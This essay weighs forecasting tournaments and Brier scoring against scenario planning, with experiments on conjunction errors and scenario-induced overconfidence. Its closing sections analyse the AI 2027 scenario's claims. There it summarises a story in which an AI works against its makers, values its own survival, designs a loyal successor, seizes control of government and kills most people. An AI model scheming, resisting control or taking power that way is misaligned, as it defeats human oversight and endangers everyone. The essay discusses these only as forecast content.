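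Scoring also eliminates vague wording. Everybody answers the same questions, so a professor can be compared directly with an amateur, which is partly why Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues value tournaments in *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014). Gardner and Tetlock wanted to go further and have both sides of a policy debate state beforehand what results they expected and what evidence would make them admit they were wrong. Their model was weather forecasters, who make explicit predictions, soon find out what happened and are among the best-calibrated professionals studied.

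The evidence that publicity itself improves forecasts is weaker than the argument for it. The experts in *Expert Political Judgment* were anonymous, so the study shows how people forecast with little reputation at stake, and we can't infer from it how they would have forecast in public. The tournament volunteers were scored, but they also got training, teammates and a lot of statistical help. Weather forecasters get feedback almost every day, which isn't possible for someone forecasting the next decade.

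Stating a number can also have social drawbacks. Tetlock imagines telling people there is a 72% chance that the IPCC is right about climate change. It would be unclear whether the speaker was a believer or a denier, and activists may well find the number an obstacle.

### The planners' reply

Even if all this holds for Greek debt and Spanish bonds, scenario planners can still say that their work concerns a different kind of future. A weather forecaster who gives rain a 30% chance can draw on records of thousands of similar days, a collection of past cases that forecasters call a reference class. A transformation that has never happened before has no obvious reference class.

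*The siren call of probability* (Derbyshire, 2017) builds on a distinction that the economists John Maynard Keynes and George Shackle made between risk and uncertainty. A roulette player faces risk, since the possible results and their odds are known. Someone who asks what the economy will look like in forty years faces uncertainty, and may not even be able to list the possible results. Derbyshire is unconvinced by the usual reply that a probability can express strength of belief instead of a frequency. He thinks subjective probability has more in common with the objective kind than its users suppose, and suffers from similar problems. In *The tyranny of the present and how to avoid it*, an essay for the consultancy Cambridge Econometrics, he argues that using probabilities makes us think we have tamed the future when we have only rearranged what we know now. He still accepts their use, so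 long as nobody relies on them exclusively.

This complaint is partly technical, because probabilities for a set of alternatives have to add up to 100%. If a planner divides 100% among four scenarios, nothing remains for a fifth that nobody has thought of, and over several decades that may be what happens. A forecaster can honestly reserve 30% for "something else", but a manager can't do much with that.

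I don't think novelty alone defeats the forecasters, though.

When IARPA asked forecasters whether Greece would leave the euro, no country had ever done so. The forecasters still did much better than chance on questions like this. They could draw on looser comparisons, such as how often governments reach a deal just before a deadline. But they were forecasting months ahead, and such comparisons are harder to trust over decades.

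Planners also worry that probabilities narrow attention to one future. If a manager hears that one scenario has a 60% chance and another 10%, the company will probably plan for the first and forget the second. Millett describes planners who therefore treat all their scenarios as equally likely and prepare for each. Chermack and colleagues likewise recommend a small set of scenarios to counter narrow thinking and overconfidence. But "equally likely" is itself a probability judgement, and an odd one, because it depends on how many scenarios the planners write. With four scenarios, each gets 25%, and adding a fifth lowers each to 20% although nothing in the world has changed.

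A case from NASA can support either side. Chermack and colleagues summarise a study of the Johnson Space Center, where a new director asked for a twenty-year strategy in 2005. A planning team wrote three scenarios that took account of the growing abilities of private companies and other countries. Many of the centre's leaders thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic, and at a retreat in 2006 they rejected the scenarios and wrote their own. Even so, the discussions helped bring about partnerships with industry. A planner could argue that a low probability on the commercial scenario would have given the leaders another reason to ignore it. A forecast scorer could reply that the leaders already put its probability near zero, and that nobody made them write that estimate down and defend it.

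Ramírez and Selin (2014), in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, think it is a mistake to choose between the two. They trace how planners have used both terms and argue that treating them as rivals has divided the field into schools and hidden useful combinations. Their paper is conceptual, and they call its findings tentative, so it doesn't establish which combinations work.

The planners' most damaging objection may be that scorable questions are often not the important ones. Tetlock largely agrees, saying that questions with rigorous criteria "have to be micro", while the debates people care about are large. Gardner and Tetlock also point out that, as far as they knew, no forecaster had predicted any of what they considered the three biggest events of early 2011: the Arab uprisings, the Japanese earthquake and tsunami, and the killing of bin Laden.

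Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about rare disasters, and his co-authors called superforecasting a "masquerade", because a good record on ordinary questions is weak evidence that someone can predict the extreme events that do most of the damage. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers reply that they never claimed their programme could measure such risks, and they concede that its methods will probably help less as events become rarer. But they think Taleb needs probabilities too, because a government can't prepare for every imaginable disaster and has to decide which ones to spend money on.

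They also argue that better forecasts reduce the effort a government wastes on false alarms at any given level of caution. In their rough illustration, a government that wants to catch 84% of real threats must accept false alarms in 67% of harmless cases if it relies on ordinary forecasters, and in 50% if it relies on superforecasters. The government still has to choose how cautious to be. These figures describe events of middling likelihood, however, and nobody knows how much of the advantage remains for catastrophes.

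### How far ahead can anyone forecast?

Tetlock conceded in 2015 that when forecasting about five years ahead, it was very hard for anyone to do appreciably better than random guessing, and that those who did still failed to beat simple extrapolation. Most questions in the IARPA tournament covered a year or less, so its results are not direct evidence about forecasts ten or twenty years ahead.

Past long-range forecasts don't settle the matter either. In *How feasible is long-range forecasting*, a review for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser found it difficult to learn much from forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead, because forecasters had often worded them too loosely to judge and had rarely said how confident they were. This supports the forecast scorers' case in one respect, since we might know much more about long-range forecasting today if people in the 1970s had attached numbers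 to their claims.

Tetlock had collected a few such numbers himself. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) examines forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 made in 1997. The forecasters estimated how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged whether borders would change through secession, war or negotiation. The last deadline was in 2022.

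| Topic | Share that came true within 25 years | Experts' average Brier score | Non-experts' average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 12% | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Changed borders | 23% | 0.097 | 0.092 |

The scores are one-sided and cover all three horizons. On nuclear weapons, the experts clearly beat both the non-experts and a benchmark based on how often such events later happened. On borders, both groups beat that benchmark, but expertise didn't help. As forecasts looked further ahead, errors also grew about two and a half times faster on borders than on nuclear weapons. So the forecasters showed some skill at long range, but it depended on the subject.

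These results support only limited conclusions. Only 15 of the forecasters counted as nuclear experts, and they spent about a minute on each country. Tetlock and his co-authors deliberately chose things that change slowly, and they admit to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". Correctly predicting that Sweden won't build a bomb doesn't show that anyone could forecast an unprecedented technology.

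The study also shows how scores for rare disasters can mislead. In 1997 the nuclear experts put the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years at 5% on average, while the others put it at 13%. No attack came, so the experts scored better. Had one come, they would have scored worse, at 0.85 against 0.73 (lower is better). A grader sees only one run of history, so people who underestimated the danger can still score well after many years without a catastrophe.

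For this reason, the paper recommends a logarithmic score for extreme risks. If an event happens, the forecaster's penalty is −ln(f), where f is the probability they gave it. Someone who said 1% gets a penalty of 4.6, twice the 2.3 for someone who said 10%. Under the Brier score, their penalties would be much closer, at 0.98 and 0.81.

Some checks don't require waiting for the future at all. If an event has the same independent chance f of happening each year, the chance that it happens at least once in T years is

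1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

If it stays constant, a 1% annual chance of nuclear war amounts to about 63% over a century. A grader can therefore immediately point out a contradiction when someone says 1% for this year and 5% for the century, unless that person expects the risk to fall steeply. Tetlock treats such consistency as a minimum requirement, but a consistent forecaster can still be wrong.

Tetlock still maintains that planners need forecasts. "What are you planning for if you can't forecast very much?" he asked at EA Global. He accepts that some long-range forecasts, such as those about the climate, can rest on strong science. For less predictable dangers, he wants forecasters to watch for early signs and keep revising their estimates. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers ask what a prudent US president would have done in the autumn of 2019 if briefings had raised the estimated chance of a pandemic in 2020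 from 1% to 10%. They also ask whether the president would have been more likely to act if the briefers had a proven record.

Tetlock accepts that his own side can make excuses too. He and his co-authors on the 25-year study write that sceptics can dismiss any successful long-range forecast as luck, while believers can blame any failure on poor training or a small sample. They want each camp to say beforehand what results would change its mind.

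## Do detailed stories sharpen judgement or distort it?

Each event a writer adds to a story gives it another way to turn out wrong. Suppose there is a 70% chance that a large US bank will replace 10,000 staff with AI by the end of 2028, and a 50% chance that its rivals will follow if it does. The chance that both happen is 0.7 × 0.5, or 35%. Even if the rivals were certain to follow, the chance of both would be no higher than 70%.

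This is the conjunction rule, which holds that several events together cannot be more probable than any one of them:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) ≤ P(A)

A long story can be improbable even if every step is likely. If a story contains 20 events, and each has a 90% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance that the whole story comes true is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has used the conjunction rule against AI 2027. But adding detail can often make a story seem more likely.

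### The Poland experiment

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman tested whether professional forecasters make this mistake. In July 1982 they recruited 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were analysts at companies, universities or research institutes, and many had used scenarios in their work.

Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of forecasters to estimate the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group for the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the superpowers would suspend relations, also in 1983. The second group's estimates should have been no higher, because relations could also break down without an invasion, but they were more than three times as high. Tversky and Kahneman found the same pattern when they asked the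 forecasters about oil and Canadian students about floods.

| Event in 1983 | Added cause | Average estimate for the event alone | Average estimate for the event and the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | The Soviet Union invades Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | Oil prices rise dramatically | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | An earthquake strikes California | 2.2% | 3.1% |

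These averages are geometric means, which keep a few very high answers from dominating the result.

The forecasters' estimates may be easier to defend than the table suggests. Someone who hadn't thought of Poland could read about an invasion, realise that it was a likely way for relations to break down, and sensibly raise an estimate that had been too low. Tversky and Kahneman can't rule this out, since no forecaster saw both versions, and they accept that people may underrate the plain event as well as overrate the vivid one.

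But people also make the mistake when they can see both versions and the extra detail tells them nothing new. Tversky and Kahneman told 115 students that a health survey had picked a "Mr. F." at random. They then asked whether it was more probable that Mr. F. had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. The second answer can't be right, but 58% of the students chose it. When the person over 55 was instead an unrelated "Mr. G.", only 29% made the mistake. Much of the error therefore seems to come from the link between the two facts. We know that older men have more heart attacks, so the combination feels natural. Scenario writers create links like this all the time, because they have to give events causes.

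Small changes to a question make the error less common. In another version of the survey question, students estimated what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. About 65% gave the second group the higher figure. This fell to 31% when students first had to estimate how many men were over 55, to 25% when the researchers asked for numbers out of 100 men instead of percentages, and to 11% with both changes. Someone reading a scenario could similarly put a probability on each main event before judging the story as a whole.

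Tversky and Kahneman thought planners could use scenarios to stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome was feasible, and help set upper or lower limits on a probability. But they called it "highly misleading" to use scenarios as the main way to estimate probabilities. One reason was the conjunction error. Another was that a story follows one path, while some outcomes can come about in many ways. Suppose a plan has ten steps and each has a 93% chance of working. A story in which the plan succeeds is easy to make convincing, because each step will probably work. But the chance that they all work is 0.93¹⁰, or about 48%, so the plan is slightly more likely to fail, and no single story can cover all the ways it might.

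They also saw why people want detail. A forecast of 6% to 9% inflation can be more useful than a forecast of 3% to 12%, although the wider range is more likely to be right. A good forecast has to give up some probability of being right in order to be more informative. On this view, a detailed story may be worth reading even though it is improbable, so long as the reader doesn't mistake the detail for evidence.

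### When experts imagine several futures

Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters each read a very short story. In chapter 7 of *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock describes what happened when experts worked through many different futures, as scenario consultants advise. The experts considered the possible break-up of Canada and the future of the Japanese economy.

Bryan Caplan summarised the results for Econlib (2006). Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities for the outcomes added up to about 100%, as they should. After it, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%. Tetlock's explanation is that the experts began with the vague idea that Canada might break up and divided it into increasingly specific stories. In one, Quebec secedes, the Maritime provinces stay with Ontario, and Alberta considers joining the United States. Each story seems quite plausible while an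 expert is picturing it, and all the other possibilities become hard to keep in mind.

Detailed stories distorted the judgement of Tetlock's open-minded "foxes" more than that of his "hedgehogs", although the foxes had made better forecasts in the rest of his study. Tschoegl and Armstrong (2007), in *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*, report that he led more foxes than hedgehogs to give probabilities that summed to more than one. LeCompte, in a review of *Expert Political Judgment* for CXO Advisory, says the effect was also larger for experts than for people outside their own field, and larger for stories about change than for stories in which things stayed the same. More detail made the effect stronger. Caplan says the worst affected were foxes who specialised in the subject. They presumably knew enough to fill in a story convincingly and were willing to take it seriously,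 whereas hedgehogs dismissed anything that didn't fit their theory.

The experts' probabilities added up to 158%, which is an error whatever later happens to Canada. Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment*, distinguish coherence, which means that judgements obey the rules of probability and logic, from correspondence, which means that they agree with the facts. Tetlock could see from the total alone that his experts had become incoherent, but he had to compare their probabilities with what happened to learn whether they had also become less accurate.

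The two are connected, because experts who discover that their numbers add up to 158% have to decide which ones to lower. LeCompte reports that hedgehogs tended to go back to the probabilities they had given before the exercise. Foxes moved towards the relative probabilities that they had developed during it. An invented example shows why this matters:

| Outcome | Before the exercise | After the exercise | After the exercise, rescaled to 100% |
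|---|---|---|---|
| Canada stays united | 70% | 68% | 43% |
| Only Quebec leaves | 10% | 30% | 19% |
| Quebec leaves and the rest fragments | 10% | 30% | 19% |
| Canada breaks up some other way | 10% | 30% | 19% |

Rescaling makes the numbers coherent but doesn't remove the distortion. The expert in this example hardly changed the first estimate, but there were three stories about a break-up and only one about unity, so the rescaled chance that Canada stays united falls from 70% to 43%. If Canada does stay united, the expert's one-sided Brier score on the question "Will Canada break up?" is 0.32 instead of 0.09, which is much worse.

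Tetlock's own results weakly suggest that the scenario exercise made forecasts less accurate. Caplan writes that the experts became less accurate because they raised their probabilities for events that didn't happen. LeCompte calls the evidence for a loss of accuracy limited, though he says that foxes suffered most. If Canada had broken up, the same inflated estimates might have scored well. Because there were so few subjects, we can be more confident that the exercise made people's probabilities incoherent than that such exercises generally make forecasts worse.

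Tetlock also found a use for scenarios in looking back. People tend to remember their forecasts as more accurate than they were, which psychologists call hindsight bias. When experts revisited how things had stood at the time of the forecast, their memories moved closer to what they had actually said. But when they imagined alternative histories, their probabilities again added up to well over 100%. In a 2015 class published by Edge, Tetlock recommended imagining alternatives to the past as "good mental hygiene", but warned that scenarios about the future can lead people to give too much probability to too many possibilities. He thinks people replace the hard question of whether a forecast is accurate with the easier one of whether it makes an interesting story.

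### Training forecasters to use scenarios

Scenarios did better in Tetlock's next project, the Good Judgment Project. During the four years of the US intelligence tournament, it taught some volunteers to reason about probability, taught others to develop scenarios, and left others untrained. The training took less than an hour a year. *Better forecasting*, a set of course notes that draws on a 2016 paper by Chang and colleagues, reports that both kinds of training improved Brier scores by around 10%, for example from 0.20 to about 0.18. The gain is modest but large for so little training, and the notes describe it as a rare case in which teaching people about their biases improved their decisions.

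The probability course covered subjects such as base rates, statistical models and common biases. The scenario course taught people to question their assumptions, look for the forces driving events and consider the best and worst cases. It also taught them to make the probabilities of all the options add up to 100%, a rule that the experts in Tetlock's earlier research had broken.

That may explain why scenarios seemed to help in one study and hurt in the other. The tournament forecasters used scenarios to reach a probability, and they knew someone would score it. The trial didn't separate the benefit of imagining different futures from the benefit of making the probabilities add up. Its questions were also mostly short-range, and nobody asked the volunteers to write a long story. So it is better evidence for using scenarios as part of forecasting than for using them on their own.

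Acting out a story may lead to better judgement than imagining it. Wright and Goodwin's *Decision making and planning under low levels of predictability* describes a 2002 study by Green in which groups of university students played the people in six conflicts and arrived at accurate forecasts of how the conflicts had been resolved. In a role play, someone argues for each side's interests, so a writer can't simply have everyone do what the plot requires.

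### Do scenarios broaden people's thinking?

Most planners in Shell's tradition would say these experiments measure the wrong thing, since Wack aimed to change managers' mental models. A scenario exercise might make people consider more possibilities, but a Brier score measures only the accuracy of their forecasts.

There is some experimental support for this. Wright and Goodwin cite a 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, who asked people either to imagine that an event might happen or to assume that it already had. Those who assumed it had happened thought of more causes for it. A company could use this by asking its managers to assume that next year's profit has fallen far below the plan's worst case and to explain what went wrong.

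However, an ordinary scenario exercise may not widen people's thinking much. In the method that Wright and Goodwin examine, a team lists the trends and uncertainties that matter to an organisation and groups them by cause and effect. It chooses the two groups that combine the greatest impact with the greatest uncertainty and builds four scenarios from them, much as Wack did in France. A team that chose two other groups might write four quite different stories.

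Participants in scenario exercises also bring their existing assumptions. In a 2004 study that Wright and Goodwin discuss, O'Brien observed that participants regularly built their scenarios around exchange rates, interest rates and the national economy. They also favoured whatever was in the news, such as terrorism. O'Brien called this "future myopia". If managers build a story from what they already believe and then find it convincing, the exercise strengthens the mental model that Wack hoped it would change.

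Scenario planning can leave out dangers even when participants raise them. Wright and Goodwin are two researchers, one of whom ran regular scenario exercises for employees of a large British defence company. Participants sometimes proposed a meteor strike or an invasion from space, but neither fits this type of scenario because the writers have to trace every event to causes in the present. Excluding an invasion from space is reasonable, but the same rule would exclude many accidents and natural disasters. Wright and Goodwin therefore suggest keeping a separate list of such shocks. They also want planners to start with an extreme result, good or bad, and work backwards to what could cause it.

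Their overall assessment is mixed. They list eight things that a method for an unpredictable world should do, and they think scenario planning clearly does four of them when planners apply it correctly. For example, it isn't limited to past data, and it raises possibilities that people would rather ignore. But they say it can fail at Wack's main aim of challenging how people already see a problem, and can leave people overconfident about one future or a narrow range of futures. They also credit it with avoiding biased probabilities, partly because it doesn't require planners to estimate probabilities.

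Planners commonly try to counter narrow thinking by inviting "remarkable people", outsiders whose views contradict the managers'. Wright and Goodwin think this probably helps, but they note that nobody has evaluated it properly. There was also no evidence that the research planners do between workshops improves the scenarios. The planning tradition therefore has a stronger claim to breadth than to accuracy, but the benefit depends on who takes part and how they are asked to think.

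### Do scenarios improve decisions?

A decision can be good even if the probability behind it is wrong. Suppose a company can spend $1 million to protect a factory against a flood that would cost it $20 million. The protection is worth buying if the chance of a flood is above 5%. The true chance is 8%, but the managers have never thought about floods and act as if it were zero. A vivid scenario then persuades them that it is 16%. Their estimate is still off by 8 percentage points, so their expected Brier score is the same, but now they buy the protection.

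Exaggeration can just as easily do harm. If the true chance is 2% and the managers already believe this, a scenario that raises their estimate to 10% will make them waste $1 million. A story is therefore more likely to improve the decisions of people who have ignored a danger than of people who have already judged it sensibly. Tetlock's foxes may have been in the second group, since they were fairly good forecasters before the exercise.

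Wright and Goodwin are mostly concerned with people in the first position. They ask whether airlines would have paid to armour cockpit doors before the attacks of 11 September 2001. According to Bazerman and Watkins, whom they cite, decision-makers had enough information to see that such a crisis could happen. But the cost of acting was immediate, the benefit was vague, and people get no credit for preventing a disaster. A scenario can make such a danger harder to deny, which might have helped an airline more than a better estimate of the odds.

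Planners can also use scenarios without relying on any single one coming true. They ask how each strategy the organisation is considering would do in every scenario. A strategy that works tolerably in all of them may be a better choice than one that makes a fortune in one and ruins the company in the others. This method is sensible, but it works only if the scenarios cover the important dangers. If economic growth ranges from −1% to 4% across the set, a strategy can do tolerably in every scenario and still fail when the economy shrinks by 6%.

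None of the experiments above followed managers to see whether they made better decisions. Researchers have studied related techniques, such as appointing someone to argue against a group's view, but Wright and Goodwin say these studies examined how valuable the techniques seemed for the decision, not whether the underlying forecasts were valid. People who enjoyed a workshop may overestimate what it did for them. For evidence about actual decisions, planners have to rely heavily on disputed cases such as Shell's.

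### One story or several?

Scenario planners can also reply that the distortion comes from reading only one story. A manager who finds one scenario in a set convincing will soon read another that contradicts it. Wright and Goodwin cite work by Kuhn and Sniezek suggesting that merely constructing scenarios can make people too confident about the future, and they propose several plausible but different chains of events as a possible remedy.

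Tetlock's results count against the strongest version of this argument. When his experts imagined several futures, their combined probabilities rose to 158%. Both stories seemed more likely than before, so the second didn't cancel the effect of the first.

But reading several dramatic scenarios may stop people from fixing on one future and still lead them to overestimate the chance of dramatic change. Someone who has read only about a break-up of Canada led by Quebec may become too sure of that path. If they then read about one led by Alberta, they will probably give the Quebec path a smaller share of the total probability. Neither story describes Canada carrying on as it is, so they may still expect too much change. To test this properly, a researcher would have to give some people one story and others several, ask everyone for probabilities, and wait for the outcome. Neither the Poland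 experiment nor Tetlock's did that.

It may also matter whether the stories come from one team or from people who disagree. During six years in Tokyo as an economist for a Swiss bank, Adrian Tschoegl found that his clients consulted several forecasters to learn both the average view and how widely opinions differed. In their review of Tetlock's book, Tschoegl and Armstrong suggest, as a rule of thumb, talking to four foxes, one optimistic hedgehog and one pessimistic hedgehog, then calculating the average and the spread. A hedgehog is useful because he won't shift his view towards the others'. Four scenarios from the same workshop may lack that independence, because the same people chose the uncertainties behind all of them.

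Tschoegl and Armstrong also cite experiments by Nemeth and colleagues in which people who argued for what they believed made others think harder about opposing views than people who had been told to disagree. Tschoegl's clients often asked whether an opinion was his own or the bank's. In his experience, clients ignore a forecaster who calls something unlikely but worth thinking about. If the same is true of scenarios, planners who disclaim belief in their stories may lose some of the influence they want. Authors who present a story as what they expect will probably get more attention, but their readers will also have more reason to mistake a vivid story for a probable one.

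## What did AI 2027 claim by calling itself a best guess?

Kahn and Wack told readers not to take their scenarios as predictions. AI 2027 does nearly the opposite, though with many qualifications. Its opening page predicts that superhuman AI will have a bigger impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution did. It presents its story as a "best guess about what that might look like", and adds that the story depicts "one of many possible futures".

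These phrases don't contradict each other, because people can make their best guess about a sequence of events and still expect something to disrupt it. But a best guess could have a 30% or a 3% chance of being roughly right, and the team gave no figure for the story as a whole.

AI 2027 states "Our goal is predictive accuracy" straight after denying that it is a recommendation. In context, the sentence mostly means that the team wrote down what they expected, not what they wanted. They repeat this in a footnote, which a commenter quotes in *se gyges response to ai 2027*, a debate on the forum LessWrong. The team writes that some people mix prediction with recommendation in the hope of creating a self-fulfilling prophecy, but that they "emphatically" do not.

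The critic in that debate replies that readers take AI 2027 as a recommendation anyway, and mainly as a warning about competition with China. The critic cites Vice President JD Vance, who said he had read it. When an interviewer asked whether the US government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause too. Another commenter thought it a success that Vance hadn't dismissed the idea of a pause. They were arguing about the story's effect on readers, which matters under the planning standard but doesn't determine whether the story is accurate.

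Kokotajlo and his co-authors also call their task impossible. They compare it to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go, except that superhuman AI would be an even larger departure from the past. They think it is worth attempting anyway, just as it is worthwhile for the US military to game out a conflict over Taiwan. Such a game can be useful even if the real war would go differently. Officers might learn that they would run short of some missile in the second week, and order more. The AI 2027 team expected a similar benefit, because describing the whole picture made them notice questions and connections they had missed. Kahn wrote scenarios for much the same reason.

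In its next sentence, however, AI 2027 gives a reason that Tetlock would prefer. It makes concrete predictions and encourages critics to state their disagreements in public, in the hope that people can "evaluate years later who was right". It therefore asks readers to value the story as both an exercise and a forecast.

Eli Lifland, one of the team, described another purpose of the scenario in August 2026 in *50*, an episode of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026). He said that a scenario is a good way to reach a wide audience because it feels more pressing or real than an abstract argument. That is probably true, but Tversky and Kahneman's experiments suggest that the same vividness can make a story seem more likely than it is.

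### How the team wrote it

Lifland wrote the first draft in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo, and Thomas Larsen joined them about six months later. Romeo Dean forecast computing power and security, and Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging. They began with the present, wrote the first period, asked "what would happen next", and carried on until they reached an ending. In the introduction to the PDF version, Kokotajlo and colleagues say that they then scrapped the draft and started again many times, and that "much of this is guesswork".

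In the finished story, AI agents are unreliable in 2025, but by early 2026 they help OpenBrain, the fictional leading company, improve its algorithms 50% faster than it could without them. Early in 2027 China steals OpenBrain's best model. By March OpenBrain has an AI that can do the work of the best human programmer, and by December it has superintelligence. Between those months, a whistleblower reveals evidence that the newest system is working against its makers, and a committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using the system.

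Lifland told Filan that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail. This is different from choosing the likeliest event at every point, which he thinks would have made the story too normal. Suppose there is a 3% chance each month of some extraordinary event, such as a war or a scientific breakthrough. In any given month the likeliest outcome is that nothing extraordinary happens, so a writer who always picks the likeliest outcome will never include such an event. But over the 33 months from April 2025 to December 2027, the chance of at least one is

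1 − 0.97³³ ≈ 63%

The team used their judgement to try to avoid this problem, without working out exactly what they were aiming for. Lifland thinks they probably still included too few surprises. But he also saw that each additional surprise would have been improbable in itself and would have given critics something to attack.

AI 2027 was accompanied by several research supplements, with forecasts of subjects such as computing power, the arrival of superhuman programmers and the goals of future AI systems. According to Lifland, the team did much of the work on computing power early and copied the results into the story. The forecasts of when AI would reach various milestones came later. They influenced the spacing of some events, but mostly they explained the team's reasoning. A grader who found a mistake in one of these later forecasts would therefore weaken the argument for the story's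 dates, but wouldn't learn where those dates came from.

The team told readers that some parts of the story deserved more trust than others.

| Part of the story | What happens | How sure the team said they were |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 to the end of 2026 | AI agents improve and begin to speed up AI research | "Substantially more grounded" than the rest, because it extends existing trends |
| Up to April 2027 | AI overtakes the best programmers, and China steals a model | The last period that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction" |
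| 2027 as a whole | AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing humans at everything | Roughly their median guess, but it could plausibly happen about five times faster or slower |
| October 2027 onwards | AI systems more capable than the best human experts pursue their own strategies | Like predicting the moves of a much better chess player |

AI 2027 allows for events in 2027 to move up to five times faster or slower than in its story, so a change that takes a year in the story could take anywhere from about ten weeks to five years. Even if the world had matched the story exactly in January 2027, the team would have found it plausible for AI to surpass humans at everything as early as mid-March 2027 or as late as the end of 2031.

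The remark about April 2027 comes from the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, which describes a four-hour game that the group has run more than 30 times. Between 8 and 14 players take over the story in April 2027, when a US company has just built a superhuman programmer and China has stolen a copy. Most games end with superintelligence, but otherwise they vary widely. Sometimes the governments leave power to the leading company, sometimes the AI does what people intended, and in a few games there is a third world war. This variety shows that the first half of the story settles little about the second, though it isn't evidence of how likely each outcome is, since the players are guessing too.

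### Two endings

The story splits into two endings in October 2027, when the committee votes on whether to keep using the suspect AI. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. The AI designs a successor loyal to itself, which gradually takes control of government and industry. In 2030, the AI that replaces this successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the slowdown ending, the company pauses for a few months, switches to a safer kind of AI and keeps it under control.

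Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first, based on what seemed most plausible to them. They then wrote the slowdown ending by asking what would most probably lead from the same starting point to a future in which humans stay in control. The race ending is therefore their best guess about what will happen, while the slowdown ending is their best guess about what would happen if humans stay in control, which is a much weaker claim. For example, someone might think there is a 25% chance that humans stay in control, and that the most likely route to that outcome is a brief pause like the one in the story, accounting for 40% of those cases. They would then give that route only a 10% chance overall.

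Lifland told Filan that the team included a second ending to show which decisions separate success from failure, and because they worried that a single ending would make them look more confident than they were. They also learned from trying to write it. They spent a while looking for a good ending that would still work if controlling AI took much longer than two or three months, but couldn't write one that seemed realistic. Shell's planners had done something similar with their "three miracles" scenario.

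Some readers who broadly agreed with the team found even the published slowdown too hopeful. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, published a friendly review, *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025). The reviewer calls the race ending the only realistic path and finds "wildly optimistic miracles" in the slowdown ending. Kokotajlo and his co-authors don't recommend the slowdown ending. They prefer the committee's decision to slow down but disagree with many of the choices people make in both endings.

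### The most likely year and the median year

Many readers took the title to mean that the team expected superintelligence in 2027. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project explains that 2027 was the modal year, the one it thought most likely. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly AI that matches human experts at almost all mental work. In April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028, meaning he saw a 50% chance of it arriving by then, and Lifland's was 2031.

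An invented forecast shows how the mode and the median can be years apart:

| Year | Chance that AGI arrives in that year | Chance that it has arrived by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 6% | 6% |
| 2027 | 18% | 24% |
| 2028 | 14% | 38% |
| 2029 | 11% | 49% |
| 2030 | 9% | 58% |
| Later or never | 42% | |

Suppose the remaining 42% is spread over the years after 2030, with no single year getting more than 9%. The mode is then 2027, because every other year has less than 18%. The median is 2030, because the running total passes 50% during that year. Someone with these beliefs can honestly call 2027 the most likely year and still think there is a 76% chance that AGI will not arrive by the end of that year.

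If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2027, a forecaster who gave it a 24% chance of arriving by then would get a good Brier score on that question, about 0.06. Someone who read the title as a certainty and repeated it as one would score 1, the worst possible. The missed date would therefore count only slightly against the team's forecast, because the team didn't claim certainty.

In the launch announcement, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander asked whether the team really thought things would move this fast and answered "Sort of no". He suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, with events moving more slowly in about 80% of the futures the team considered possible. This is consistent with calling 2027 the mode, as the 76% in the invented forecast shows.

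The team also kept 2027 partly for convenience. When they started writing, Kokotajlo's own median was 2027. By February 2025 it had moved to 2028, mostly because of an argument Lifland had been developing with another researcher. Alexander says they kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's modal year, and because it would have been "annoying to change". Lifland agrees that moving the story by a year or two would have taken a lot of work. Keeping 2027 wasn't dishonest, but a forecaster who only had to change a number would have had less reason to do so.

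A story written step by step also tends to move too quickly. Suppose a project has four stages, and each has a 60% chance of taking 3 months and a 40% chance of taking 9. If a writer gives every stage its most likely length, the project takes 12 months. But all four stages have only a 13% chance of going that quickly, and the median for the whole project is 24 months. This effect doesn't explain the year in AI 2027's title, which came from Kokotajlo's overall estimate. It is still a reason to expect events to take longer than they do in a story built from the most plausible next step.

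Another problem with the mode is that it depends on how the possibilities are grouped. If we group the invented forecast into two-year periods, 2026–27 gets 24% and 2028–29 gets 25%. The most likely period is now 2028–29, although the forecaster's beliefs haven't changed. The median doesn't depend on the grouping in this way.

The difficulty is worse for questions without natural units, such as what an AI will want. Suppose an AI has a 40% chance of adopting the goals its makers intended and a 10% chance of adopting each of six wrong goals. The intended goals are the single most likely outcome, yet the AI is 60% likely to have wrong ones. Lifland's account suggests that the team dealt with this by first choosing what they thought was the most likely answer to large questions, such as whether the AI would be misaligned, and then filling in the details. In the story, the AI comes to value influence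 and its own survival for their own sake. Lifland recalled giving that outcome a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

"Best guess" therefore means several different things in AI 2027. The year is a mode, the speed of progress during 2027 is roughly a median, and many of the details are examples the team considered unlikely but had to choose to have a story.

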